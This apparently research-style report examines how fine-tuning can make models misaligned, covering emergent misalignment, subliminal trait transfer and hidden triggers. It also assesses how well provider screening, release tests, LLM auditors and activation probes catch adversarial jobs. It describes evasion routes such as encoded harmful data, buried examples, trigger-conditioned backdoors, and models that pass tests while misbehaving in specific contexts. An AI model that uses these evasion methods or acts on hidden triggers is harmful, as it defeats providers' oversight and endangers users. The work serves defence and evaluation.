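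Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to act evil. On average, the prompted models showed almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), which they take as a rebuttal of the persona explanation. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 in Olmo-3.1-32B, where it was practically the same as after fine-tuning. Personas that grow stronger near the training data would fit most of these results, and neither side has ruled that out.

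Researchers on all sides of this debate have trouble measuring misalignment. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge model's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.60. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers. It can also be hard to tell malice from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and excludes questions from the subject of the training data. In tests on eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single percentage describes what went wrong poorly. The effect still appeared under these stricter checks, and models trained on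 good answers to the same prompts showed almost none of it.

### Undoing the change with good data

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, reduced them to 0.5%. They variously report needing 120, 200 or a few hundred good examples, far fewer than the 6,000 that had caused the problem.

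The repair reduced all the misaligned behaviours on a wider set of tests, but some did not return fully to their original levels. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good data from another subject seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

Rao and colleagues tested how robust such reversals are by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first the result looked even better than OpenAI's, because some 40 safe examples realigned the model and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

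Their study covered one model and mainly one dataset, so it does not overturn the result for GPT-4o. It does suggest that part of an apparent recovery can be a change in style that is easily mistaken for a change in conduct. Domingues and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some remedies produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave in particular contexts.

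### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, a careful expert could have found the fault in the training data by reading it. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the sequences. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment rather than a preference for owls.

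van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main result in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. A student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. A student whose teacher had favoured him did so in about 78%. For one of the animals, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the biased teacher's numbers from neutral ones, and it did barely better than chance, which gives some idea of how little there is for a data filter to find.

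The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Even in Qwen, some animals became less popular after the model was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured them.

The main limit on subliminal learning is that teacher and student normally have to start from the same model, or from closely matched ones. For a teacher whose weights differ slightly from the student's, a short calculation suggests why. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ. For any input, the difference between their outputs is then about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each weight affects the output. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

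δ = η JᵀJΔ, and so δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. This means that imitating the teacher's output never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about, and usually moves them closer. If the student had started from unrelated weights, most of the difference between the outputs would have nothing to do with the trait, and the argument would fail.

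Often, though, the teacher is the same model the student starts from, with a system message that gives it the preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a message acts much like a steering direction, and that the student learns a similar direction from the teacher's numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student hardly picked up the preference.

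Blank and colleagues also tested the shared-model condition by checking whether a trait's direction helped a model predict text from a teacher with that trait. Directions from Qwen and OLMo-3 helped most reliably with text from the same model, and OLMo's directions made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. Directions did help between two versions of OLMo-3, which fits the idea that closely related models are similar enough to meet the condition. This test provides evidence about the mechanism, since they did not train a student on another model's numbers in it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise used only teachers and students with the same starting point, and notes that transfer between different models would be closer to practice.

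In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a quirk of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In their experiments on open-weight models, the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to vanish when the system message in testing differed from the one in training. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

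In the laboratory, the effect largely depends on adapters and an unchanged system message. Both are ordinary commercial practice, so this dependence is not very reassuring for a commercial service. Nief and colleagues also note that Cloud and colleagues got stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's service than with open-weight models, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how that service trains models.

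*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that models can pass on more than a harmless preference for owls in this way, including a hidden trigger, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated task. The paper presents these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but says the transfer depends heavily on the exact set-up.

### From the laboratory to a customer's upload

A customer can cause emergent misalignment by supplying only data, and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show that it can happen in commercial models. Evidence about newer closed models is indirect, because the replications and critiques from 2026 all trained open-weight models. Van der Weijden and colleagues say they had to because the GPT-4.x fine-tuning used in the original work was no longer available to them. Li and colleagues did find the effect in Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model. The effect has also tended to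 be stronger in more capable models, so there is little reason to expect it to fade by itself.

An honest customer with accurate data seems to run a fairly small risk. Models trained on correct answers showed almost no broad misalignment in experiments by OpenAI and by Domingues and colleagues, so training on the insurer's letters should be safe if the categories are right. None of these studies tested the effect of a large number of wrong categories.

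Most of the evidence comes from machine-written datasets that are consistently bad, which few businesses would upload by accident. Results for human-written data are less clear. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after a little training even on harmless human text, but its answers also became somewhat incoherent, so the cause may have been general damage to the model.

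If the misconduct is worst on subjects close to the training data, as Li and colleagues found, then the users of a narrow product are the most exposed to it, since they mostly ask about the subject the model was trained on. A provider that tests with general questions would be testing where the effect is weakest.

Subliminal learning is a risk for customers who train on another model's answers, and OpenAI's guide suggests using answers from a larger model. On present evidence, a teacher from an unrelated model family should pass on few hidden traits. The risk is higher when the examples come from the model the customer is about to train, or from an earlier fine-tuned version of it, which can easily happen when a business trains in several rounds. The provider can tell whether two closed models share a starting point, but customers usually can't.

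## How do providers screen training data, and what can screening miss?

A provider's first chance to stop a harmful fine-tuning job comes before training, when it has only the customer's file. Checking the file takes little compute compared with training a large model on it and then testing the result. The check relies on a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of harmful content such as violence or hate.

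Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes such a check as it worked in 2025 for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It runs automatically while the service imports the data:

1. The service evaluates the data for four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness.
2. It compares what it finds with a severity level that Microsoft has set in advance.
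3. If any category exceeds that level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the category. Otherwise training begins.

Customers can't change the severity level, even if they have set up their own filters. Microsoft is less strict with finished models, for which its *Default safety policies* describes all the safety settings as configurable. A customer whose data fails pays nothing for the job and can correct the file and try again.

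In the general procedure, a classifier gives each example x a score s_c(x) for each category c, and each category has a threshold t_c.

flag(x) = 1 if s_c(x) ≥ t_c for at least one category c, and 0 otherwise

reject the file if flag(x₁) + flag(x₂) + … + flag(xₙ) > k

The provider sets the thresholds t_c and the allowance k, the number of flagged examples it allows in one file. If k = 0, the provider rejects the whole job over a single flagged example. Microsoft doesn't publish its allowance. OpenAI's seems to be above zero, because the error message that its customers have posted includes the phrase "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The message also gives another possible reason, that the file attempts to create outputs that violate the policies, and customers can't tell from the message which reason applies.

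### How accurate is a moderation classifier?

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Suppose a provider tests a classifier on 10,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, and tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Texts flagged | Of these, harmful | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
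|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40% |
| Low | 300 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 2.07% |

(The numbers are invented.) At the high threshold, the classifier rarely flags harmless texts but misses half the harmful ones. Using the low threshold catches nearly all the harmful texts, but two-thirds of the texts flagged are harmless. The false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, looks small in every row because there are so many harmless texts.

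Researchers compare classifiers without choosing a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every threshold. The area under this curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. It ranges from 1 for a perfect classifier down to the share of harmful texts in the test, 0.01 in the example, for one that assigns scores at random.

OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to developers as a free public tool. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of text:

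| Category | Area | Narrower category within it | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Stated intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the classifier recognises sexual content very well but is much worse at recognising advice on how to commit illicit acts. That would be a problem for fine-tuning, since a malicious customer is more likely to want the illicit advice. The gap would not be surprising, because sexual writing has a distinctive vocabulary, while instructions for a crime can look much like any other instructions.

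I would not lean on the ranking too hard, though.

The area depends both on how well the classifier works and on how common harmful texts were in the test, and a narrower category is always rarer than the broad one that contains it. Rarity alone could therefore explain why all seven narrower categories in the table have smaller areas than the broader categories that contain them. The area of 0.637 for threatening harassment may reflect a shortage of threats in the test data as much as any difficulty in recognising them.

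The same dependence makes it hard to apply these figures to customers' files. The medium threshold in the invented example catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. If a fifth of all texts are harmful, 98% of its flags are correct, but if one text in 10,000 is harmful, only about 2% are. Most businesses that buy fine-tuning are presumably honest, so their files should be much closer to the second case.

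OpenAI ran its tests on public data available in September 2024, including tweets, forum posts and online comments. A training file contains prompts paired with answers, often in dry business language, so the tests are weak evidence of accuracy on that kind of text.

The check on training files may also differ from the public moderation tool. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* said that training data went through both the public tool and a second system built on GPT-4. The combination may well be more accurate than the table suggests, because a large language model can weigh context that a small classifier misses. OpenAI's published figures cover only the public tool.

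### The price of a strict rule

A false positive rate that looks negligible for one text becomes serious for a file. Suppose the classifier flags a share a of harmless examples, independently of one another, and the provider rejects any file with a flagged example. A harmless file of n examples is then rejected with probability

P(reject) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, its errors are independent, and the provider rejects any file with a flagged example. A harmless file of 1,000 examples would then have a 63% chance of rejection (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A file of 50 examples, the number OpenAI advises customers to start with, would have a 5% chance, while a file of 10,000 would almost never pass. To keep wrongful rejections of the 1,000-example file below 1%, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless example in 100,000.

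If the provider rejects the same file only when it contains five or more flagged examples, the chance of wrongful rejection drops from 63% to about 0.4%. But a file with four or fewer flagged examples then passes even if those examples are truly harmful, because the rule counts flags without separating correct ones from mistakes.

The weakest assumption here is that false positives are independent. They cluster by customer, because a business's letters or conversations tend to be about the same things. An insurer that handles claims for assault and burglary might have 2% of its harmless letters flagged for violence, or about 20 in a file of 1,000. The more forgiving rule would then reject the file almost every time. A florist's file might pass under either rule, so an average false positive rate describes neither customer well.

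### What rejected customers report

Developers' complaints are consistent with this, although they are anecdotal. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (2025), Gabriela Ayala wrote that Microsoft's check had flagged 70 examples for violence. Her organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. The organisation already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval evidently didn't cover training data.

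A researcher who used language models to classify political discourse described a similar problem in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The researcher reported that GPT-4o mini's fine-tuning check had rejected a file containing some crude language and political argument, as well as a public benchmark of political tweets. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but removing any would spoil the comparison for a researcher who wants to test models on the same data.

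Many developers first cleaned their files with OpenAI's public moderation tool, but this didn't help. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the rest. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, another developer removed every example with even one flagged category, which left 6% of the original file, and that was blocked too. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer asked whether OpenAI applied a hidden threshold to the file as a whole.

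The mismatch also ran in the other direction, since one developer in the thread about GPT-4o mini had trained on some examples that the public tool flagged. The check seems to vary with the model too. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. A provider has reason to screen more strictly for more capable models, since altered versions of them could do more harm.

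Two companies that sell the same model can evidently screen training data by different standards. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described using OpenAI's moderation tool to clean a file that included film and television dialogue. Microsoft still rejected the file for violence.

None of these posts shows how often files are wrongly rejected. Customers whose files pass have no reason to post, outsiders can't inspect the files, and someone whose file deserved rejection could have posted the same complaint. The reports of a mismatch with the public tool are more credible than the rest, because several developers describe it independently and OpenAI had announced a second system.

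These developers were most frustrated that they didn't know which examples to fix. If a provider named the offending lines, honest customers would save days of trial and error, but malicious customers would learn the classifier's limits. That may be why the messages are vague, though OpenAI doesn't give a reason in them.

Some false positives occur when screening mistakes discussion of harm for promotion of it. OpenAI warns developers that its public tool can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, and tells them to treat scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block. Refusal examples in a training file help preserve a model's refusals, but each example must include a request that the model should refuse. A crude check would flag these requests, which could discourage customers from including the examples.

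Classifiers can also learn to associate particular groups of people with hate, because hateful texts mention those groups so often. OpenAI tried to correct this by training an earlier version of its classifier on 69,000 additional synthetic examples, which used similar sentences to describe demographic groups and objects such as blankets. The average area under the curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Without this kind of correction, a classifier might wrongly flag legitimate training data, such as a charity's collection of letters from refugees.

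Screening can also fail an honest customer by letting too much through. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a developer ran every prompt in a dataset through OpenAI's public tool before training, but the fine-tuned model still occasionally produced violent or discriminatory language. The developer suspected that the tool had missed abusive material in the data. That is plausible, but the training could also have changed the model's behaviour even if no single example was abusive.

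### Harmless examples, harmful file

A better classifier would make fewer of the errors described so far. But no improvement to the classifier can remove the limit that comes from scoring examples one at a time, because a model's behaviour after training depends on the combined effect of all the examples in the file.

A straight line fitted to a few points is enough to show the problem. The usual method, least squares, gives the line a slope of

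slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two coordinates. Take the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Both averages are 0.5, the four products in the numerator are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, and the slope is 0. The line has learned that x tells you nothing about y.

If only (0,0) and (1,1) are kept, the numerator and denominator are both 0.5, so the fitted line has a slope of 1 and y rises as fast as x. If a rule forbade this slope and an inspector enforced it by checking that each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, all four points would pass, including the two that produce the forbidden slope.

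A stricter range would not help the inspector, because any check that looks at one point at a time and accepts all four must also accept any subset of them. To block the pair, the inspector would have to reject (0,0) or (1,1), which would also block the harmless set of four. The same is true of training files. If a harmless file contains a smaller file that teaches something harmful, a scorer that judges each example separately cannot accept every example in the larger file and still reject one in the smaller file, however intelligent the scorer is.

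This can happen to the insurer without anyone intending it. Its staff might have sent letters from one district to the fraud team more often than the facts warranted. Each decision would look defensible by itself, since any letter might deserve a second look, and only a comparison across districts would reveal the pattern. The model may learn the pattern from the file as readily as it learns the forty categories.

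A language model is far more complicated than a line, so the line example proves only that checking training examples one at a time can't be sufficient in principle. Experiments in which models stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In subliminal learning, a file's effect also depends on which model the customer trains, which can't be determined from the file's text.

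### Three kinds of gap

Screening can therefore miss harm for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The classifier may be unable to detect the meaning of an example. Its score then reflects only the surface of the text, and adjusting the thresholds does not help. Replacing or supplementing a small model with a larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, should reduce this problem over time but is unlikely to eliminate it, because the provider has to work out the meaning of data that the customer already understands.

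A file can also pass screening when the classifier labels every example correctly, because the provider tolerates a certain number of flags and the file has too few harmful examples to exceed it. Lowering the allowance would catch these files but, as worked out above, it would also reject more files from honest customers, mostly those with large files or difficult subjects. A provider could reduce these rejections by sending borderline files to a human reviewer, although this would take staff and mean that people read confidential data.

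Screening can also miss examples that are harmless individually but harmful together. Using a more accurate classifier or allowing fewer flagged examples doesn't help, because no single example contains anything to flag.

Stanford HAI (2024) and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) report that researchers have shown such gaps on commercial services.

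Screening is still useful. Openly harmful examples weaken refusals far more than harmless ones do, and they are also the easiest for a classifier to detect. Removing them blocks the easiest method of misuse and protects honest customers who have unknowingly bought or collected contaminated data. Screening is much less reliable against customers who have planned how to evade it.

### Looking at the file as a whole

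The argument about single examples applies only to checking them one at a time. An inspector who can't find the forbidden slope by looking at individual points could find it immediately by looking at all of them together, or by fitting the line and measuring its slope. For a language model, the equivalents are analysing the whole dataset and testing the trained model.

Analyzing a whole dataset can be as simple as counting. The insurer or its provider could compare how often letters from each district carry the fraud label, and one table would show the pattern that no single letter reveals. But someone has to suspect that districts matter before making that comparison. A large file allows an enormous number of other comparisons, most of which will turn up meaningless differences.

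Egler and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as an auditor. It could request examples from a training file, look for patterns across them and rate the risk of the whole fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. They ran 20 separate audits on each of eight adversarial jobs, whose data had passed moderation, and five benign ones. With access only to the training data, the auditor caught the adversarial jobs in 23.1% of audits at a false positive rate of 1%. A random adversarial audit would have a higher risk rating than a random benign one about 85% of the time, counting ties as half.

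Catching fewer than a quarter of such jobs is a modest result, but checks on single examples had caught none of them. The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because it represents one audit out of 100, and those audits covered only five benign datasets, which can't represent the variety of files that thousands of businesses upload. The auditor also did poorly on files where a handful of examples showed no sign of anything wrong. For those files, the provider has to train the model and then examine it.

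## How well can tests and audits find an altered model before release?

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a fine-tuned model for safety before the customer may use it. OpenAI's test covers 13 categories. Nine of them, including hate, violence, sexual content and instructions for illicit acts, are also in its public moderation tool. The other four are advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, two grades of sensitive data, and propaganda. Each category has its own pass threshold, but OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds or the number of test prompts.

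OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its evaluation platform shuts down on 30 November 2026, five weeks before the last customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

Microsoft tests for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in training data. Its system simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and rates the answers. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model, receives a message naming the kinds of harm found, and isn't charged for the training. In Microsoft's general safety evaluations, one GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts, and another labels the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The release test uses Microsoft's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works similarly.

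Microsoft's service logs only whether a model was judged deployable. This protects confidential data, but a model that barely passed looks the same in the records as one that never gave a harmful answer.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of the prompts of some kind. The chance that it gets through n independent tests of that kind without a failure is

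(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen test prompts produce none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 harmful answers in a million such requests.

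Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than this. If the provider spreads the 1,000 prompts evenly over 13 categories, each gets about 77, and finding no failures in one category only puts its failure rate below 3.8%. If the model that grades the answers detects only 80% of the harmful ones, the overall limit rises from 0.3% to 0.37%. Tolerating a few failures also weakens the result, since five failures in 1,000 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 1%. A hundred prompts reworded ten times each don't count as 1,000 independent tests.

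Test results apply only to prompts similar to those tested, and this limit matters more than any of these corrections. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, like one that Betley and colleagues trained, it can pass any test whose prompts don't contain that trigger, whether there are a thousand prompts or a million. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make a trillion phrases.

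Egler and colleagues altered models for a study of auditing and found that several looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions in the ordinary way but severely unsafe when the questions matched the conditions in the training data. In one example, the share of harmful answers to the same set of requests rose from 4% to 57% when those conditions were added.

A test made up of harmful requests can miss an altered model that still refuses them, such as one with emergent misalignment or one that quietly steers users towards a product.

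### An auditor with the data and both models

An audit examines the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model together. Auditors can use the data to decide what to test for, then test both models to see whether their suspicion is right.

In their October 2025 study, Egler and colleagues also gave their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, access to both models. It had no special training for the task. The full set of tools let it

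- read individual training examples;
- get a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model produced in chunks so that no example went unread;
- put the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers;
- run a fixed benchmark, the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues;
- run a tailored version of that benchmark, with the requests changed to match the training data;
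- write and run Python code.

The auditor could use these tools in any order and as often as it liked. It then wrote a report and gave the job its risk score, s. The instructions reserved the top scores, 9 and 10, for severe, systematic safety failures. They told the auditor to consider whether the model still refused harmful requests, whether any harmful answers were specific enough to be useful, whether harmless requests also got harmful answers, and whether the problem was confined to one subject. To turn the score into a decision, the researchers set a threshold τ:

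flag the job if s ≥ τ

Of the eight adversarial jobs, two trained the model to comply with harmful requests when given a particular system message, two hid harmful content in an encoding, one mixed a few bad examples into a large file, one used insecure code, one combined insecure code with a trigger, and one passed on misalignment through sequences of numbers. The five benign jobs used two public instruction datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, instructions in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the user requested for teaching. The researchers trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service, so the adversarial jobs had evidently passed the checks OpenAI applied at the time.

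The study included more than 1,400 audits, with 160 of adversarial jobs and 100 of benign ones for each set of tools. The table shows how often the audits caught adversarial jobs at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
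| Data, questions, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2%, achieved with all the tools. Every kind of adversarial fine-tuning job was detected at least some of the time.

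I would treat the 56.2% as a rough figure. It comes from a threshold of 9, at which one of the 100 benign audits raised a false alarm. Avoiding that false alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. The row above it has the same tools except Python, yet detection at a 1% false positive rate was only 4.2%. Python alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, and at a 5% rate the two rows are almost equal. Much of the gap probably comes from how one or two benign audits happened to score.

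### What the auditor needed to see

Questioning the models was almost useless without the data, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. The fixed benchmark had the same weakness. Once the auditor had read some examples, it could form a guess and test it. For jobs with encoded content, it learned the encoding from a few examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The fine-tuned model answered, while the base model couldn't interpret the question.

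The summaries helped with a different problem, which is that an auditor that reads a few dozen lines of a long file will usually miss a handful of bad ones. The fine-tuning job with buried examples largely escaped detection until the researchers added the summaries.

The job that passed on misalignment through numbers was the hardest to catch. When the auditor did flag it, it often mistook the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get around refusals, and tested the model accordingly. The job with a trigger got some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included material on "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers. If so, the auditor may do worse on kinds of tampering that nobody has written about yet.

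The choice of auditor also mattered. When it could only inspect the data and question both models, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of adversarial jobs at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign jobs suitably low scores but was poor at drawing out harmful behaviour. The researchers chose Sonnet over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. A provider could have the same problem, since an auditor has to write harmful requests.

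### Safety lost by accident

The auditor often gave benign jobs high scores too, and some of these alarms were justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or helpful. Qi and colleagues had shown that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca can weaken refusals. With more tools, the auditor got better at finding such weaknesses, but the study counted these findings as false positives because the customer meant no harm.

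The study labels each fine-tuning job adversarial or benign according to what the customer intended, but a release decision also depends on what the model does. A provider might reasonably hold back a model from a benign job if it refuses half as many harmful requests as before, and release it if it refuses only slightly fewer. Egler and colleagues also acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of an ordinary model. Comparing the altered model with the base model helps, but only if the auditor tries equally hard with both.

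Other alarms were less justified. The auditor rated the protein job as risky because it mistook the training data for false medical information. It could easily make the same mistake with data from an honest customer in a specialised field.

Small losses of safety are also hard to measure. Suppose the insurer's base model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning doubles this to 4%. On a benchmark of 330 requests, the two models would be expected to give about 7 and 13 harmful answers. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need to test each model on about 1,100 requests. It would need somewhat fewer if it gave both models the same requests and compared their answers to each one.

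A threshold of 9 makes this problem worse. Under the scoring instructions, a model with "some concerning responses in specific contexts" gets a 5 or 6, so a model that has become moderately unsafe by accident would pass even if the auditor described it correctly. Lowering the threshold would catch it but would also flag many harmless jobs.

### Most flagged jobs would be honest

In the study, 160 of every 260 audits concerned an adversarial job. On a commercial service, such jobs are presumably rare. If a share π of all jobs is malicious, and the audit flags a share d of the malicious jobs and a share f of the honest ones, then the share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

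πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider audits 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. An audit that matched the study's best result would catch about 56 of these and miss 44. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999, so only about 5% of the 1,055 flagged jobs would be malicious.

| Malicious jobs in 100,000 | False positive rate | Malicious jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flagged jobs that are malicious |
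|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 562 | 990 | 36% |

The numbers of malicious jobs are invented because no provider has published real ones. Better detection would hardly change the second row. Even if an audit caught all 100 malicious jobs, they would make up only 9% of the jobs it flagged if it still flagged 999 honest ones. Cutting false positives tenfold raises that share much more, but the third row assumes that detection stays at 56%, and the study gives no reason to expect that.

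The 56% is also an average over equal numbers of eight kinds of adversarial job. Malicious customers would, if they could choose, prefer the kinds that are hardest for audits to detect, so the real figure could be much lower.

Blocking all 1,055 jobs automatically would turn away about 18 honest customers for every malicious one. The company could have people review the flagged jobs instead. At two hours per job, this would take about 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person, which seems affordable for a large company. The auditor's report makes the work easier, because a reviewer can repeat the prompts that produced harmful answers instead of searching for them. But the reviewer also has to judge whether an answer about proteins is dangerous or just technical.

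An audit that used only the training data and questions to both models took several minutes and about 24 turns. It cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job in the study. Audits with the full set of tools cost more. Running the $1 audit on 100,000 jobs would cost $100,000 and catch only about 20 of the 100 malicious jobs, or roughly $5,000 for each one caught.

Egler and colleagues also tried running ten audits on each job and giving the reports to another auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before setting the final score. With the same two tools, this arrangement caught 49.4% of adversarial jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. This may be the study's most useful result for a provider, because single audits vary a lot and the final review seems to remove many of the false alarms. By simple multiplication,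 it would cost at least $11 per job, or about 9% of the average training cost.

Finding no false positives, like finding no failures in a release test, only puts an upper limit on the true rate. If the researchers also ran 100 benign audits here, that limit is about 3% by the 3/n rule. At a 3% rate, audits of 99,900 honest customers' jobs would wrongly flag almost 3,000. The 3% limit is too optimistic because the audits covered only five benign models.

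### Reading the model's internal state

Everything the auditor learned about the fine-tuned model came from its answers. A provider hosts the model and can also look inside it. In August 2025, Youstra and colleagues, in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested a classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while it processes a text. Their classifier is a linear probe. It takes the activations h at the last token of the text, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. In its usual form, a probe turns this sum into a probability of harm:

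P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The probe is tiny compared with the language model and adds almost no computation.

This approach could help with encoded requests, because the fine-tuned model has to decode them to answer, and their meaning may then be detectable in its activations. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B on each of several harmless and harmful datasets. They trained a single probe on activations from many of these models and held out some harmless tasks and some encodings for testing, including one encoding of a type that was not in the probe's training data.

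On the seven sets of encoded harmful requests, the probe's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100%. OpenAI's moderation tool caught practically none of them. A version of Claude explicitly told to watch for hidden messages scored 100% on most sets but 45.8% on one. The fine-tuned models did better when the researchers asked them to judge the requests, scoring at least 87.4% on every set. But a provider can't rely on a fine-tuned model's judgment, because the customer could also train it to judge badly.

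The probe did much worse when the researchers trained it only on harmful requests in plain text. Adding one family of encodings to the training data improved it greatly, and adding more families helped a little more. The probe can evidently recognise new variations, but it needed examples of the general method first.

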